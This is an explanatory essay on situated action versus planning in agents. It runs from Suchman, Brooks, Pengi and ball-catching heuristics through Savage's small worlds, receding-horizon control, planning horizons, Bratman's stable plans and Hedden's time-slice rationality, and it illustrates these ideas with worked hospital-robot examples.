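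In the terms of the previous section, the program's information was not a sufficient statistic for what the users wanted, because it was the same whether someone was starting to copy a book or had already made a loose copy of it. The designers could have fixed this case by recording which jobs were complete. But Suchman thought that other unanticipated troubles would always arise, and that people succeed in conversation because they can repair misunderstandings as they occur. In another session, a pair asked for five copies, received one, and wondered what to do next. They needed help with the missing copies, but the program could only offer the next step.

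She concluded more generally that plans help people decide what to do and explain it afterwards, but that people have to work out the details as they go. Her example was a shopping list, which specifies what the shopper should bring home but not which aisle to visit first or how to choose between brands. Her study is good evidence that this program had too little information about its users, but it doesn't show that a better model of them would have been useless.

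### Brooks's robots

Earlier robots often worked in a cycle of sensing, building a model, planning and acting. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks argued that a central model was unnecessary for much of what animals do. He pointed out that evolution took far longer to produce insects that can move around and survive than to get from insects to human reasoning. He inferred that moving and perceiving are harder to develop than reasoning, and proposed to build them first.

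Rodney Brooks connected sensors to motors through layers, each of which produced a complete behaviour. On his first robot, Allen, the lowest layer kept the robot away from obstacles. A second layer made it wander by choosing a new direction about every ten seconds, and a third made it head for distant places that its sonar detected. The lowest layer kept running alongside the others, so Allen could head for a far corner and still avoid a person who stepped in front of it.

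Another robot from Brooks's laboratory, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. Its arm reached out when its wheels had stopped. The parts of the program that controlled the wheels and the arm did not need to exchange messages, because the arm's part could detect that the wheels had stopped. Herbert's hand closed when something came between its fingers, so it needed no special rule to take a can that someone offered it. Brooks called this approach using the world as its own model.

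The method helps an embedded agent keep up with changes in its surroundings. If somebody moves a chair, a stored model goes out of date, but the robot's next sensor reading shows where the chair is now. However, sensor readings don't show what is behind a closed door. Maja Matarić, who worked with Brooks, gave a robot called Toto a map of landmarks so that it could return to places it could no longer detect.

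Critics often treated Brooks as an opponent of all representation. A later history of his paper, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his complaint that he was criticized for "advocating absolutely no representation". He mainly argued against the objective model used in traditional artificial intelligence, which has a separate entry for each object and tracks it over time.

### Pengi

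*Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) applied similar ideas to a video game. Spector's *Situated Activity* explains that the player moves a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. The penguin and the bees can kick blocks to make them slide, and a sliding block kills whatever it hits.

Planning several moves ahead takes a lot of computation in the game Pengi plays. If each of 10 bees can move in four directions, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations of moves at every step. Pengi chooses an action based on the current screen, without searching through these combinations, and chooses again a moment later. It identifies relevant objects by their relation to the penguin, for example as "the bee chasing me".

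Pengi's behavior looked planned. It could get behind a block and kick it at a bee, for example, though the program contained no plan to do so. But the rule "kick a block that is in line with a bee" is useful only because blocks slide in straight lines. Agre and Chapman had put this prediction into the design, so the program did not have to work it out during the game.

Matthew Ginsberg objected that programs of this kind need an answer prepared for every situation. Thirty yes-or-no inputs already produce more than a billion situations, and each additional input doubles the number. He challenged such programs to stack lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that plans are neither necessary nor always useful for activity, and described a program similar to Pengi that solved the problem. The program did not need a huge table because one rule about "the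 block I need next" applies to many arrangements. Ginsberg's objection is still serious for tasks whose situations cannot be grouped in this way.

An agent can also arrange its surroundings to make its rules simpler. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill (1997) studied the conventions agents maintain for this purpose. A cook who always puts dirty pans on the left and clean ones on the right can see which pans still need washing. This works only if everyone in the kitchen follows the convention.

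### Vera and Simon's reply

In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) defended the older view that thinking is the manipulation of symbols. They counted any pattern as a symbol if it stands for something and the system can use it. By this definition, Pengi's marker for the bee chasing it is a symbol, and so is a signal that stands for an obstacle in one of Brooks's robots. They therefore argued that these systems were examples of the symbolic approach. They also doubted that systems with few symbols could be extended to complex tasks.

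Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action*, replied that Vera and Simon had confused the symbols people create and interpret, such as words and maps, with structures in the brain. He saw no reason to assume that the two are similar in kind. He allowed that both could be called "symbols", but thought that a science of symbols would have to explain how the different kinds develop and what they do. The philosopher Peter Slezak, in *Situated cognition*, agreed that Vera and Simon had answered many of the claims made against them, but thought they had overlooked an important reading.

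Vera and Simon were right that Pengi and the robots have internal states that stand for things. But their definition of a symbol is so broad that it might also include the position of the metal strip in a thermostat, which stands for the temperature. Showing that a system uses symbols in this sense therefore reveals little about how it works, and doesn't show whether it predicts anything. Pengi's marker, for example, counts as a symbol but refers to a bee that is on the screen now.

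### Looking again instead of remembering

Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz (1995), in *Memory Representations in Natural Tasks*, tested how much people remember when they are free to look again. Participants used a mouse to copy a pattern of eight coloured blocks on a computer screen, taking blocks from a supply area, while an eye tracker recorded their eye movements.

The participants most often looked at the pattern, picked up a block, looked at the pattern again, and put the block down. Ballard and colleagues inferred that participants got the block's colour from the first look and its position from the second. Doing this for every block would take 16 looks at the pattern, while a person who remembered four blocks at a time would need only two.

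The participants could remember more. When the experimenters moved the pattern so far away that participants had to turn their heads to see it, the participants looked less often and relied more on memory. Evidently, they avoided the effort of remembering unless looking took even more effort.

A simple model shows how such a trade-off might work. Suppose that a look takes $L$ seconds, that a person memorizes $k$ blocks at each look, and that each block then costs $ck$ seconds of extra effort because of the load on memory. The total time per block is

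$$\frac{L}{k} + ck$$

which is smallest when $k = \sqrt{L/c}$. If $c$ is half a second, it is best to remember one block when a look takes half a second, two when it takes 2 seconds, and three when it takes 4.5 seconds. Looking has to become much more expensive before it pays to remember many blocks.

Draschkow, Kallmayer and Nobre (2021) found a similar pattern in *When Natural Behavior Engages Working Memory*. Participants copied arrangements of objects in virtual reality, and in some trials they had to move further to see the original. They remembered slightly more when looking took more effort, but they still used less memory than people can in standard laboratory tests.

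People retain some information from one look to the next. In 1998, Hayhoe, Bensinger and Ballard repeated the copying task but changed the colours of blocks while participants' eyes were moving. Participants often failed to report the change but looked at the pattern for longer afterwards. The effect was larger when several blocks changed, which suggests that they had retained information about the whole pattern.

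### Turning the pieces in Tetris

In Tetris, shapes made of four squares fall one at a time, and the player turns and shifts each one to fit the pile below. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, found that players often turned a piece more than was needed to place it. Clark and Chalmers quote figures from this research: turning a piece by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 0.1 seconds, plus about 0.2 seconds to choose the button, while imagining the same turn takes about 1 second.

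Kirsh and Maglio called the extra turns epistemic actions, actions an agent takes to get information. They contrasted these with pragmatic actions, which bring the agent physically closer to its goal. Players also sometimes moved a piece to the side wall and back before dropping it from a height, which let them check its column by counting from the wall.

This does not show that skilled players do without mental prediction. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray reported in 2011 that extra rotations become less common as players become more expert. An expert may recognize where a piece will fit without seeing it turned.

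A player can use the screen in this way because turning a piece is quick and easy to reverse. But the final drop cannot be undone, so the player has to judge beforehand whether the piece will leave room for later ones.

### The geometry of a catch

In 1968, the physicist Seville Chapman showed that a fielder can catch a high ball without forecasting where it will land. Let $\alpha$ be the angle at which the fielder looks up at the ball. The fielder only has to run so that $\tan\alpha$, the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder, increases at a steady rate.

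First consider a fielder standing exactly where the ball will come down. Suppose that there is no air resistance, that the ball is in the air for $T$ seconds, and that its horizontal speed is $v$. Its height above the fielder's eyes at time $t$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}g\,t(T-t)$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance is $v(T-t)$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\tan\alpha = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}g\,t(T-t)}{v(T-t)} = \frac{g}{2v}\,t$$

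The tangent increases by the same amount every second. It doesn't do so for a fielder standing anywhere else along the ball's path. For a ball that travels 40 metres in 4 seconds, the values are:

| Where the fielder stands | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Change in the tangent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 m away, so the ball will land behind | 0.59 | 1.31 | 2.94 | speeds up |
| 40 m away, where it will land | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.47 | steady |
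| 50 m away, so the ball will land in front | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.74 | slows down |

If the tangent speeds up, the fielder should run back, and if it slows down, the fielder should run forward. Now suppose that a running fielder keeps it increasing at a steady rate $c$. If $h$ is the ball's height and $d$ its horizontal distance, then $h/d = ct$, and so

$$d = \frac{h}{ct}$$

When the ball comes down to eye level, $h$ is zero, so $d$ is zero too, and the fielder has reached the ball. This second calculation does not assume a particular curve, so the rule would still work if wind or air resistance changed the ball's path, as long as the fielder could see the ball and run fast enough to keep the rate steady.

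For a ball hit to one side, the fielder can also run so that the ball stays in a constant compass direction. In 1995, McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser proposed a different rule, in which the fielder controls the vertical and horizontal angles together.

Experiments support such rules. In 1996, Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes reported that fielders ran at speeds that kept the tangent increasing steadily. They often reached the ball while still running, instead of running straight to the landing place and waiting. All the main theories predict similar paths for a normal ball, so Fink, Foo and Warren changed the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight in *Catching Fly Balls in Virtual Reality* (2009). The fielders' behaviour fit Chapman's rule, but not the rule of McBeath and colleagues or the theory that fielders use a model of the ball's flight to predict where it will land.

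### When a fielder has to predict

Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, asked what a fielder would do if they used a model as well as possible. They modelled the catch as a POMDP. The fielder keeps a belief about the ball's position and speed, plans the rest of the catch, takes the first step, then looks again and replans. The fielder aims to be close to the ball when it lands and to stay fairly certain of its position throughout, without wasting energy.

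The simulation also gave the fielder physical limits. Belousov and colleagues set the fielder's top speed from Usain Bolt's sprint data and made running backwards slower than running forwards. The fielder saw the ball most accurately when looking straight at it, and noticed changes only after a delay.

Belousov and colleagues first simulated an experiment by McLeod and colleagues in which the ball flew 15 metres in 3 seconds and the fielder started about 6 metres from where it would land. The simulated fielder watched the ball all the way. The tangent of $\alpha$ increased steadily, and the direction of the ball stayed constant to within 5 degrees. Although the program contained none of the four rules that researchers had proposed, the simulated fielder followed all of them about as closely as the people in the original experiments had, even when all the distances were doubled.

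A fielder's path alone therefore can't show whether the fielder used a rule or a model. The change of flight in Fink and colleagues' experiment is a better test, because a fielder who predicted the landing place only at the start would run to the wrong spot. But a fielder who constantly updated a prediction would also respond to the change, so the experiment counts most strongly against a single early prediction.

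In a second test, the ball flew over the fielder's head and landed about 14 metres away after 3 seconds, too far for the fielder to reach in time by running backwards. The best policy was to turn away from the ball, run forwards at full speed, and turn to look again near the landing place. None of the rules described this catch, even at the end when the fielder was watching the ball. A fielder who can't see the ball can't follow a rule based on its angle, and so must keep some estimate of where it is going. Belousov and colleagues quote the physicist Peter Brancazio, who wrote that the best outfielders do turn their backs on the ball.

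They then varied the delay and how predictable the ball's flight was. The fielder relied on prediction when the delay was long and the flight was predictable, turning towards the landing place and running there as fast as possible. When the flight was hard to predict, the fielder kept turning round to check. When the delay and the unpredictability were both severe, the fielder missed.

A person takes about 0.2 seconds to react. That delay is 7% of the flight for an outfielder with 3 seconds to catch a ball, but half the flight for a baseball catcher receiving a pitch that takes 0.4 seconds. The catcher therefore has to start moving a hand towards a place the ball has not yet reached.

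Belousov and colleagues did not test any people themselves. They describe their result as a computational-level explanation, which means it identifies the problem a fielder's behaviour solves but not how the brain solves it. A person could follow Chapman's rule without doing any of the simulation's calculations.

Studies of eye movements give more direct evidence that people predict. In Diaz, Cooper, Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2013), people in virtual reality had to hit a ball after it bounced. Before the bounce, they looked at a place the ball would later pass through. When the experimenters changed how bouncy the ball was, the participants learned to look in a different place. Nothing they could see before the bounce showed them where to look, so they must have used their experience of earlier balls.

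More recent theoretical work also finds that the best policy depends on the task. *No Free Lunch in Ball Catching* (Höfer, Raisch and colleagues, 2018) compared rules based on angles with controllers that predict the ball's flight, and found that each was better under different realistic conditions. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) derives the exact best policy for pursuing a target that moves at a constant velocity. If the pursuer's distance from the target along the way doesn't matter, the best policy is close to heading straight for where the target will be. If the pursuer is penalized for being far from the target, it does better to chase the target's current position. An agent may therefore chase a target even when the target's future position is easy to predict.

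Prediction helps most when the surroundings carry the target away. *Optimal tracking strategies in a turbulent flow* (2023) used simulations to compare a pursuer using the best possible control with pursuers that react to present conditions, for example by heading straight for the target. The pursuer with the best control caught the target in some episodes where the others failed, and did up to six times better in the rarest cases. But calculating that control requires complete knowledge of how the flow will develop, which no embedded pursuer would have.

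The claim that catching requires no prediction is therefore true only under certain conditions. A fielder doesn't need to work out where the ball will land if the ball stays in view, there is time to react and the fielder can run fast enough while watching. Even then, Chapman's rule depends on information about the future, since a change in the tangent shows whether the ball will land in front of the fielder or behind.

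### Acting on what is absent

The fielder can rely on a simple rule because everything the rule depends on is visible. In general, an agent can act on its present observation alone if that observation is a sufficient statistic for choosing the best action. The agent usually needs more than its present observation when its task involves absent, imaginary or merely possible things. In 1994, Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called such problems "representation-hungry".

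A desert ant faces such a problem when it has to return to a nest it cannot see. Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006), in *The Ant Odometer*, let ants walk 10 metres from their nest to some food along a narrow channel. They then lengthened some ants' legs with pig-bristle stilts, shortened the legs of others, and put the ants in a second channel with no nest. Unaltered ants walked about 10.2 metres before searching for the nest. Ants on stilts walked 15.3 metres, and those with shortened legs walked 5.75 metres. The ants had evidently stored a measure of distance that depended on their steps. Such a record can be very small, but the ant has to keep it because nothing in the second channel shows how far away the nest is.

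Suchman introduces her view of action by quoting the anthropologist Gerald Berreman, who contrasts European navigators, who follow a charted course, with navigators from Truk, in Micronesia, who respond to wind, waves and stars as they go. The Trukese navigator cannot describe his course, but he can point to his destination at any moment. If the destination is an island beyond the horizon, he can do this only by keeping track of something he cannot see. He therefore needs a representation of where he is going, even though he has no detailed plan.

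Future events create a similar difficulty. Suppose the hospital robot is on the fourth floor at 11:50 pm, its charger is on the ground floor, and the lifts stop at midnight. Its battery is half full, and the lift in front of it looks and works exactly as it did at noon. A rule that responds only to the lift and the battery can't prompt the robot to leave now. The staff could solve this by putting up a sign that the robot can read, so it doesn't have to remember when the lifts stop. But somebody has to know about the closure in advance to write the sign, and the robot has to treat the words as information about the future.

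## Planning with a limited view

A robot that has to leave before the lifts stop needs a plan, but it can't plan for everything that might happen. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage described this difficulty with two proverbs. An agent that follows "Look before you leap" works out where every option leads before choosing one, while an agent that follows "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" leaves some decisions until later.

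In Savage's theory of rational choice, an agent considers the possibilities before acting. It lists every state the world might be in and gives each a probability. It also gives each possible consequence a utility, a number for how good it would be, and chooses the act with the highest average utility. Savage pointed out that, taken to the extreme, this would mean choosing a policy today for the rest of one's life, down to the smallest detail. He thought nobody could plan even a picnic or a game of chess this way.

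Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reports that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his decision theory outside a small world. Binmore objects that Savage's successors treat the theory as the rational way to make every choice. *Making decisions in large worlds* uses two proverbs to distinguish small worlds from large ones. A world is small if one can always look before leaping, and large if it contains bridges that one can't cross before coming to them.

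### Small worlds

Savage also defined a small world more technically as a simplified version of a decision that lumps many detailed states together. Suppose the hospital robot has to take a blood sample to the laboratory. The lift takes 2 minutes if it is free and 10 if it is busy, and the ramp always takes 5. The robot's small world has two states, "lift free" (80%) and "lift busy" (20%). If arriving in 2 minutes is worth 10, in 5 minutes 7, and in 10 minutes 0, the lift has an average value of 8 and the ramp 7, so the robot takes the lift.

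The robot has not considered why the lift is busy. Suppose the lift is busy only in emergencies, when a quick delivery matters four times as much. Arriving in 5 minutes is then worth 28 when the lift is busy, and the ramp's average value is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 28 = 11.2. The lift is still worth 8, so the robot should have taken the ramp.

In general, let $a(s)$ be the consequence of act $a$ in the small-world state $s$, and $u(c)$ the utility that the small world gives to consequence $c$. Let $v(c,s)$ be the average value of $c$ over all the detailed situations that $s$ lumps together. The small-world and full calculations are

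$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(a(s)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_s P(s)\,v(a(s),s)$$

They agree on every choice if $v(c,s) = u(c)$ in every state, meaning that a consequence is equally good on average whatever the state. This condition does not hold in emergencies.

The fault can be hard to see from inside the small world. A robot that allowed for emergencies would multiply the 20% by four, giving both states the same weight. It would make the same choices as a robot that ignored emergencies and thought the lift was busy half the time. Those choices would satisfy all of Savage's rules for consistent preferences, but anyone who inferred the robot's probabilities from its choices would get 50% instead of 20%. Savage called such a small world a pseudo-microcosm.

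To check the condition, an agent has to average over the details its small world leaves out, and this requires the larger model it was trying to avoid. Savage thought people would rarely be misled in practice, but admitted that he couldn't define a usable test. An agent can sometimes find a particular fault without a complete model. For example, the robot might receive complaints about samples that arrived late on busy days. But it learns of the fault only after making the mistake, which doesn't help if the mistake can't be undone.

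### Plan, act, observe, plan again

Receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, combines the two proverbs. At each time step, the controller does the following:

1. It observes the present state.
2. It predicts the results of possible actions over the next $k$ steps and finds the sequence with the lowest total cost.
3. It takes only the first action in that sequence.
4. It observes what happened, discards the rest of the plan and starts again, looking one step further into the future than before.

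Suppose a drone has to hover above a mark in gusty wind. At time $t$ it is $x_t$ centimetres from the mark, it corrects its position by $u_t$, and a gust pushes it by $w_t$, so that $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t$. Each step costs $x_t^2 + u_t^2$, which penalizes both distance from the mark and effort. If the drone knew every future gust and had a long flight ahead, its best correction would be

$$u_t = -0.62\,(x_t + w_t + 0.38\,w_{t+1} + 0.15\,w_{t+2} + 0.06\,w_{t+3} + \cdots)$$

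Each gust has about 38% of the weight of the one before it. A gust 10 steps away has less than a ten-thousandth of the weight of the next one, because the drone will have time to deal with it. If no gust pushes the drone more than 1 cm, ignoring all but the next $k$ gusts changes the correction by at most $0.38^k$ cm.

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation-based Regret Analysis of Predictive Control in Linear Time Varying Systems*, proved a general result of this kind. They measured regret against a controller that knows the whole future from the start. Over $T$ steps,

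$$\text{regret} = O(\lambda^k\,T)$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant below 1 and $O(\ldots)$ means "at most a fixed multiple of". The regret falls exponentially as the forecast gets longer. If the task becomes twice as long, the controller can keep the same limit on its total regret by looking one step further ahead if $\lambda$ is 0.5, or seven steps further if it is 0.9.

The proof compares the best plans for two slightly different futures. If a disturbance changes at one moment, the best state at another moment changes by an amount that shrinks exponentially with the time between the two moments. This is similar to how influence decays over distance.

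Lin and colleagues assume that the next state is a linear function of the present state, the action and the disturbance, though the coefficients may change over time. Each cost function must rise smoothly in every direction from a single minimum. The controller must be able to move the system from any state to any other within a fixed number of steps, with no limit on the size of its actions. The forecasts must be exact for all $k$ steps, and $k$ must exceed a certain minimum. The theorem therefore applies to an agent that has exact forecasts over a limited horizon and can always correct its mistakes.

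### Why a poor model favours a shorter plan

Most agents have to learn their models, and the models' errors accumulate over a long plan. If each step of a prediction has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a 20-step prediction has a 36% chance of being right at every step.

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies this problem in Markov decision processes, where the agent sees the complete state. The task has a discount factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, which determines how much later rewards count in the agent's final score. The agent may plan with a smaller factor $\gamma$, which gives later rewards less weight. A factor of $\gamma$ corresponds to looking roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead.

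Suppose the agent knows the rewards and estimates the effect of each action by trying it $n$ times in every state. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its regret is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}} - \gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R \;+\; \frac{2R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2SA\,\Pi_\gamma}{\delta}}$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible reward, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. $\Pi_\gamma$ is the number of policies that could be optimal for the given rewards if the agent knew nothing about the effects of its actions.

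The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and it disappears when $\gamma = \gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second term is the loss from an inaccurate model, and it grows as the agent looks further ahead. At $\gamma = 0$ the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so only one policy is possible (unless there are ties) and errors about what happens next can't affect its choice. As $\gamma$ rises, more policies become possible, and the agent is more likely to choose one that looks good only because of errors in its data. More data reduce this risk, so the best horizon gets longer as the model improves.

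The formula explains the direction of the effect but is too loose for choosing a horizon. In a problem with 10 states, 2 actions, rewards up to 1 and $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$, no agent can lose more than 100. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, $\delta$ is 0.05 and all 1,024 policies are possible, the formula's limit on the loss falls below 100 only after about 2,700 trials of every action in every state.

In experiments, shorter horizons helped with far less data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds of this size and gave the agent between 5 and 50 short random walks in each to learn from. The best $\gamma$ rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below about 0.65. The agent did best when it looked about three steps ahead, even though the task counted rewards over about a hundred steps.

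A similar effect appeared when the agent had a perfect simulator but limited computing time. The agent planned by simulating possible futures, and an intermediate depth worked best for each number of simulations. The best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000. An embedded agent may therefore have a reason to look less far ahead even if its model is correct.

An agent can choose a planning horizon from its own data, without knowing the true world. Jiang and colleagues also had an agent learn one model from part of its data, plan with several horizons, and score the resulting policies on a model learned from the rest. Choosing the horizon this way did nearly as well as the best fixed horizon for each amount of data. The horizon can also vary by state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that learns how quickly its model's errors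 build up around each state and plans fewer steps ahead where they build up fastest.

In the random worlds, however, the effects of a bad move soon faded, because each action could lead to any of five randomly chosen states out of ten.

### A step the agent can't take back

Suppose the hospital robot can work upstairs, where it makes one delivery an hour and can recharge, or go down a steep ramp to the basement. In the basement it would make two deliveries an hour, but it couldn't recharge or climb back up, and its battery would last 10 hours. The robot has 1,000 hours of work ahead and a perfect model.

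| How far ahead it looks | Deliveries it expects upstairs | Deliveries it expects in the basement | Choice | Actual deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 5 | 10 | basement | 20 |
| 10 hours | 10 | 20 | basement | 20 |
| 19 hours | 19 | 20 | basement | 20 |
| 21 hours | 21 | 20 | upstairs | 1,000 |

Looking 19 hours ahead is no better than looking 5 hours ahead. The regret is 980 deliveries for every horizon below 20 hours and zero for every horizon above that, instead of falling exponentially as the horizon grows. Replanning doesn't help either, because a robot with a 5-hour horizon has already been in the basement for more than 5 hours when it first foresees the flat battery.

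Lin and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply here because the robot can't get from the basement to the upper floors. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari looked for features of a problem that limit the loss from planning over a short horizon when the model is accurate. Some of these features depend only on the rewards, and others only on how actions change the state. In this hospital, any such limit on the loss would have to be at least 980.

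The robot could avoid the trap without a longer plan if it rejected every plan that doesn't end within reach of a charger. It would then reject even a one-hour plan that included the ramp. Control engineers use similar conditions on the end of a plan, and Lin and colleagues prove one of their results for a controller whose plans must all end at the target state. Such a rule lets the robot account for a fact about the distant future while planning only a short way ahead. But somebody has to know that fact, and a robot with too little data for a long plan may not have learned that the ramp works in only one direction.

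### Plans that stay closed

Receding-horizon control recomputes the whole plan at every step. This is sensible if planning takes almost no time, but Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) point out in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that the world may change while an agent is still deciding what to do. They argue that an agent with limited time for reasoning needs plans that are partial and stable.

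A partial plan leaves details open. Someone can decide to buy a book today without deciding which route to take to the shop or which card to pay with. Suchman also held that people work out such details as they go, but Bratman and his colleagues give the plan a larger role. The plan to buy the book gives the person a definite problem to solve, how to get to the shop, and lets her dismiss options that conflict with it, such as spending all her money on lunch when she has no other way to pay for the book.

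An agent does not readily reconsider a stable plan. In the design that Bratman and colleagues propose, a quick filter rejects options that are incompatible with the agent's plans. A separate mechanism, the filter override, lets an incompatible option through if it meets certain conditions, such as offering a large saving, and the agent then weighs that option against its plan. Bratman and colleagues call the agent cautious when it reconsiders and bold when it does not.

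Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. She sets off to fix a faulty display and brings a new picture tube because she expects to replace the old one.

| What Rosie finds | What she does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | reconsiders and turns it up | caution pays |
| She could repair the old tube, which would be slightly better | reconsiders and repairs it | caution costs more time than it saves |
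| She could repair the old tube, but it would soon fail again | reconsiders and replaces it anyway | caution wastes time |
| A spare tube that is worse than hers | keeps to her plan | boldness pays |
| A spare tube that is slightly better, and comparing them would be easy | keeps to her plan | boldness doesn't pay |
| A spare tube that is slightly better, but comparing them would delay important work | keeps to her plan | boldness pays |

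No design can get every case right. Rosie cannot know whether reconsidering is worthwhile without knowing how it will turn out, and if she knew that, she would not need to reconsider. Engineers can make her bolder so that she wastes less time, but she will then miss more opportunities. They can only choose a rule that works well on average. For instance, if tubes are very expensive, she should reconsider whenever she sees a way to avoid replacing one.

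### How often to reconsider

*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) tested how often an agent should reconsider its plans, using a simulated world called Tileworld. Holes appeared on a grid, and the agent scored points by reaching them before they vanished. A bold agent finished each plan before making another, while a cautious agent reconsidered after every step. The bold agent scored more when the world changed slowly, because the cautious one spent too much time thinking. This reversed when the world changed quickly, because the bold agent kept heading for holes that had gone.

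A simple calculation shows why. Suppose reconsidering takes $c$ steps, the agent does it every $\tau$ steps, and its plan has a small chance $r$ of going out of date at each step. An outdated plan wastes half of the interval on average, so the share of time lost is roughly

$$\frac{c}{\tau} + \frac{r\tau}{2}$$

which is smallest when $\tau = \sqrt{2c/r}$. If reconsidering takes one step and plans go out of date once in 200 steps, the agent should reconsider every 20 steps, and it loses about 10% of its time. If the world changes four times as fast, it should reconsider every 10 steps, and it loses about 20%.

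This calculation assumes a fixed schedule. If an agent can, with little effort, detect relevant events such as the disappearance of the hole it is heading for, it can keep its plan until one of them triggers the filter override.

### Time-slice rationality

Bratman's view gives an agent's earlier decisions some authority over what it does now. The philosopher Brian Hedden denies that the past has any direct authority of this kind. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, defends two claims about what a person ought to believe:

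- Synchronicity: what you ought to believe now doesn't depend directly on what you believed at other times. Your past matters only through its effects on your present state of mind.
- Impartiality: your beliefs about your own past or future opinions should have the same role as your beliefs about other people's opinions.

His book *Reasons Without Persons* also covers action. Lenman's *Reasons without Humans* quotes the book's claim that "all requirements of rationality are synchronic", meaning that they concern a person at a single time.

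One of Hedden's arguments uses a machine that destroys a traveller in New York and creates exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the original traveller. Hedden argues that we don't need to settle this to know what the copy in Los Angeles should believe, because her present evidence is enough. But conditionalization, the standard rule for revising beliefs, ties a person's new beliefs to her own old ones, so what the copy should believe under this rule depends on whether she is the original traveller.

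Another argument concerns memory. In a story by Frank Arntzenius, a coin toss decides whether you travel to Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by the sea, the guardians replace your memories of the trip with false memories of the mountains when you arrive. If you go by the mountains, you are certain of your route on the way, but once you arrive, your memories would be the same whichever route you had taken. Hedden concludes that your confidence should drop to 50%. Conditionalization would keep you certain, since you have learned nothing new about your route. Ordinary forgetting raises the same problem, because someone who has forgotten what she had for breakfast ten years ago shouldn't still be certain that it was cereal.

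The best-known defence of conditionalization is that people who violate it can end up taking bets that guarantee a loss. Suppose you give $E$ a 50% chance, and $H$ a 75% chance if $E$ is true, but you will give $H$ only 65% if you learn $E$. A bookmaker can offer you two bets now and another if $E$ turns out to be true. Each bet looks fair when you take it, but together they cost you $5 whatever happens. Hedden compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Neither prisoner has to be irrational, and he thinks the same is true of your earlier and later selves. The comparison is less convincing if you can foresee the loss, since your earlier self, unlike a prisoner, can then avoid it by refusing the first two bets.

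Other critics point out that reasoning takes time. Podgorski (2016) argues that even if Synchronicity is true, there could still be rational requirements on mental processes. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) proposes one such requirement, that agents fill in the details of what Bratman calls partial plans. Someone who intends to buy a book but hasn't chosen a route is not irrational at any moment before she has to leave. If she never gets round to choosing, the fault seems to lie in what she did over that whole period. A defender of Hedden could reply that she was irrational at the moment when it became too late to wait.

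### When the reason for a plan is gone

Suppose the hospital robot reads a notice at 8 am that engineers will close the left-hand lift at 3 pm. It plans to use the right-hand lift, which is a minute further away, and deletes the notice to save memory. At 3 pm, nothing it can see shows that the left-hand lift is closed.

If the robot still has the plan, both views can recommend the right-hand lift. Bratman's reason is that nothing has happened to justify reopening the plan. Hedden's would be that the plan is present evidence, like advice from a colleague who read the notice. Suppose the left-hand lift closes on 10% of afternoons. When it is going to close, the robot plans to use the other lift 90% of the time, and otherwise it does so by mistake 5% of the time. Given the plan, the probability of a closure is

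$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = \frac{2}{3}$$

If trying a closed lift wastes 10 minutes, choosing the left-hand lift wastes 6.7 minutes on average, compared with one minute for the longer route.

The plan summarizes the evidence that the robot has forgotten. It is useful only because the robot would probably have made a different plan if it had read something different. In the Shangri La thought experiment, a traveller who finds that she intends to bet on the mountains learns nothing from that intention if the guardians could have planted it along with her memories, but a diary that they can't alter would help her.

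Now suppose the robot has lost both the notice and the plan. It takes the nearer lift and wastes 10 minutes. Hedden would say that it chose rationally, and Bratman's theory gives it no reason to do otherwise, because it no longer has a plan to keep. A rule to follow its old evidence would give better results, but the robot couldn't apply it because it had made the mistake of storing too little at 8 am.

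In a less extreme case, the robot has forgotten the notice but still knows that the left-hand lift is closed. Whether it still has evidence of the closure depends on what counts as evidence. *Memory, Belief and Time* discusses Timothy Williamson's thesis that a person's evidence is everything she knows and nothing else. On this thesis, the fact that the lift is closed is itself part of the robot's evidence.

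The two views differ more in practice when time is short. Suppose the right-hand lift's doors will close in one second, and the robot needs five seconds to work out the probability above. Its present evidence supports taking that lift, but it can't work this out before the doors close. A robot built to keep its plans gets in at once. Hedden's theory may still be correct about which choice is rational, but Bratman's explains how a slow reasoner can make that choice in time.

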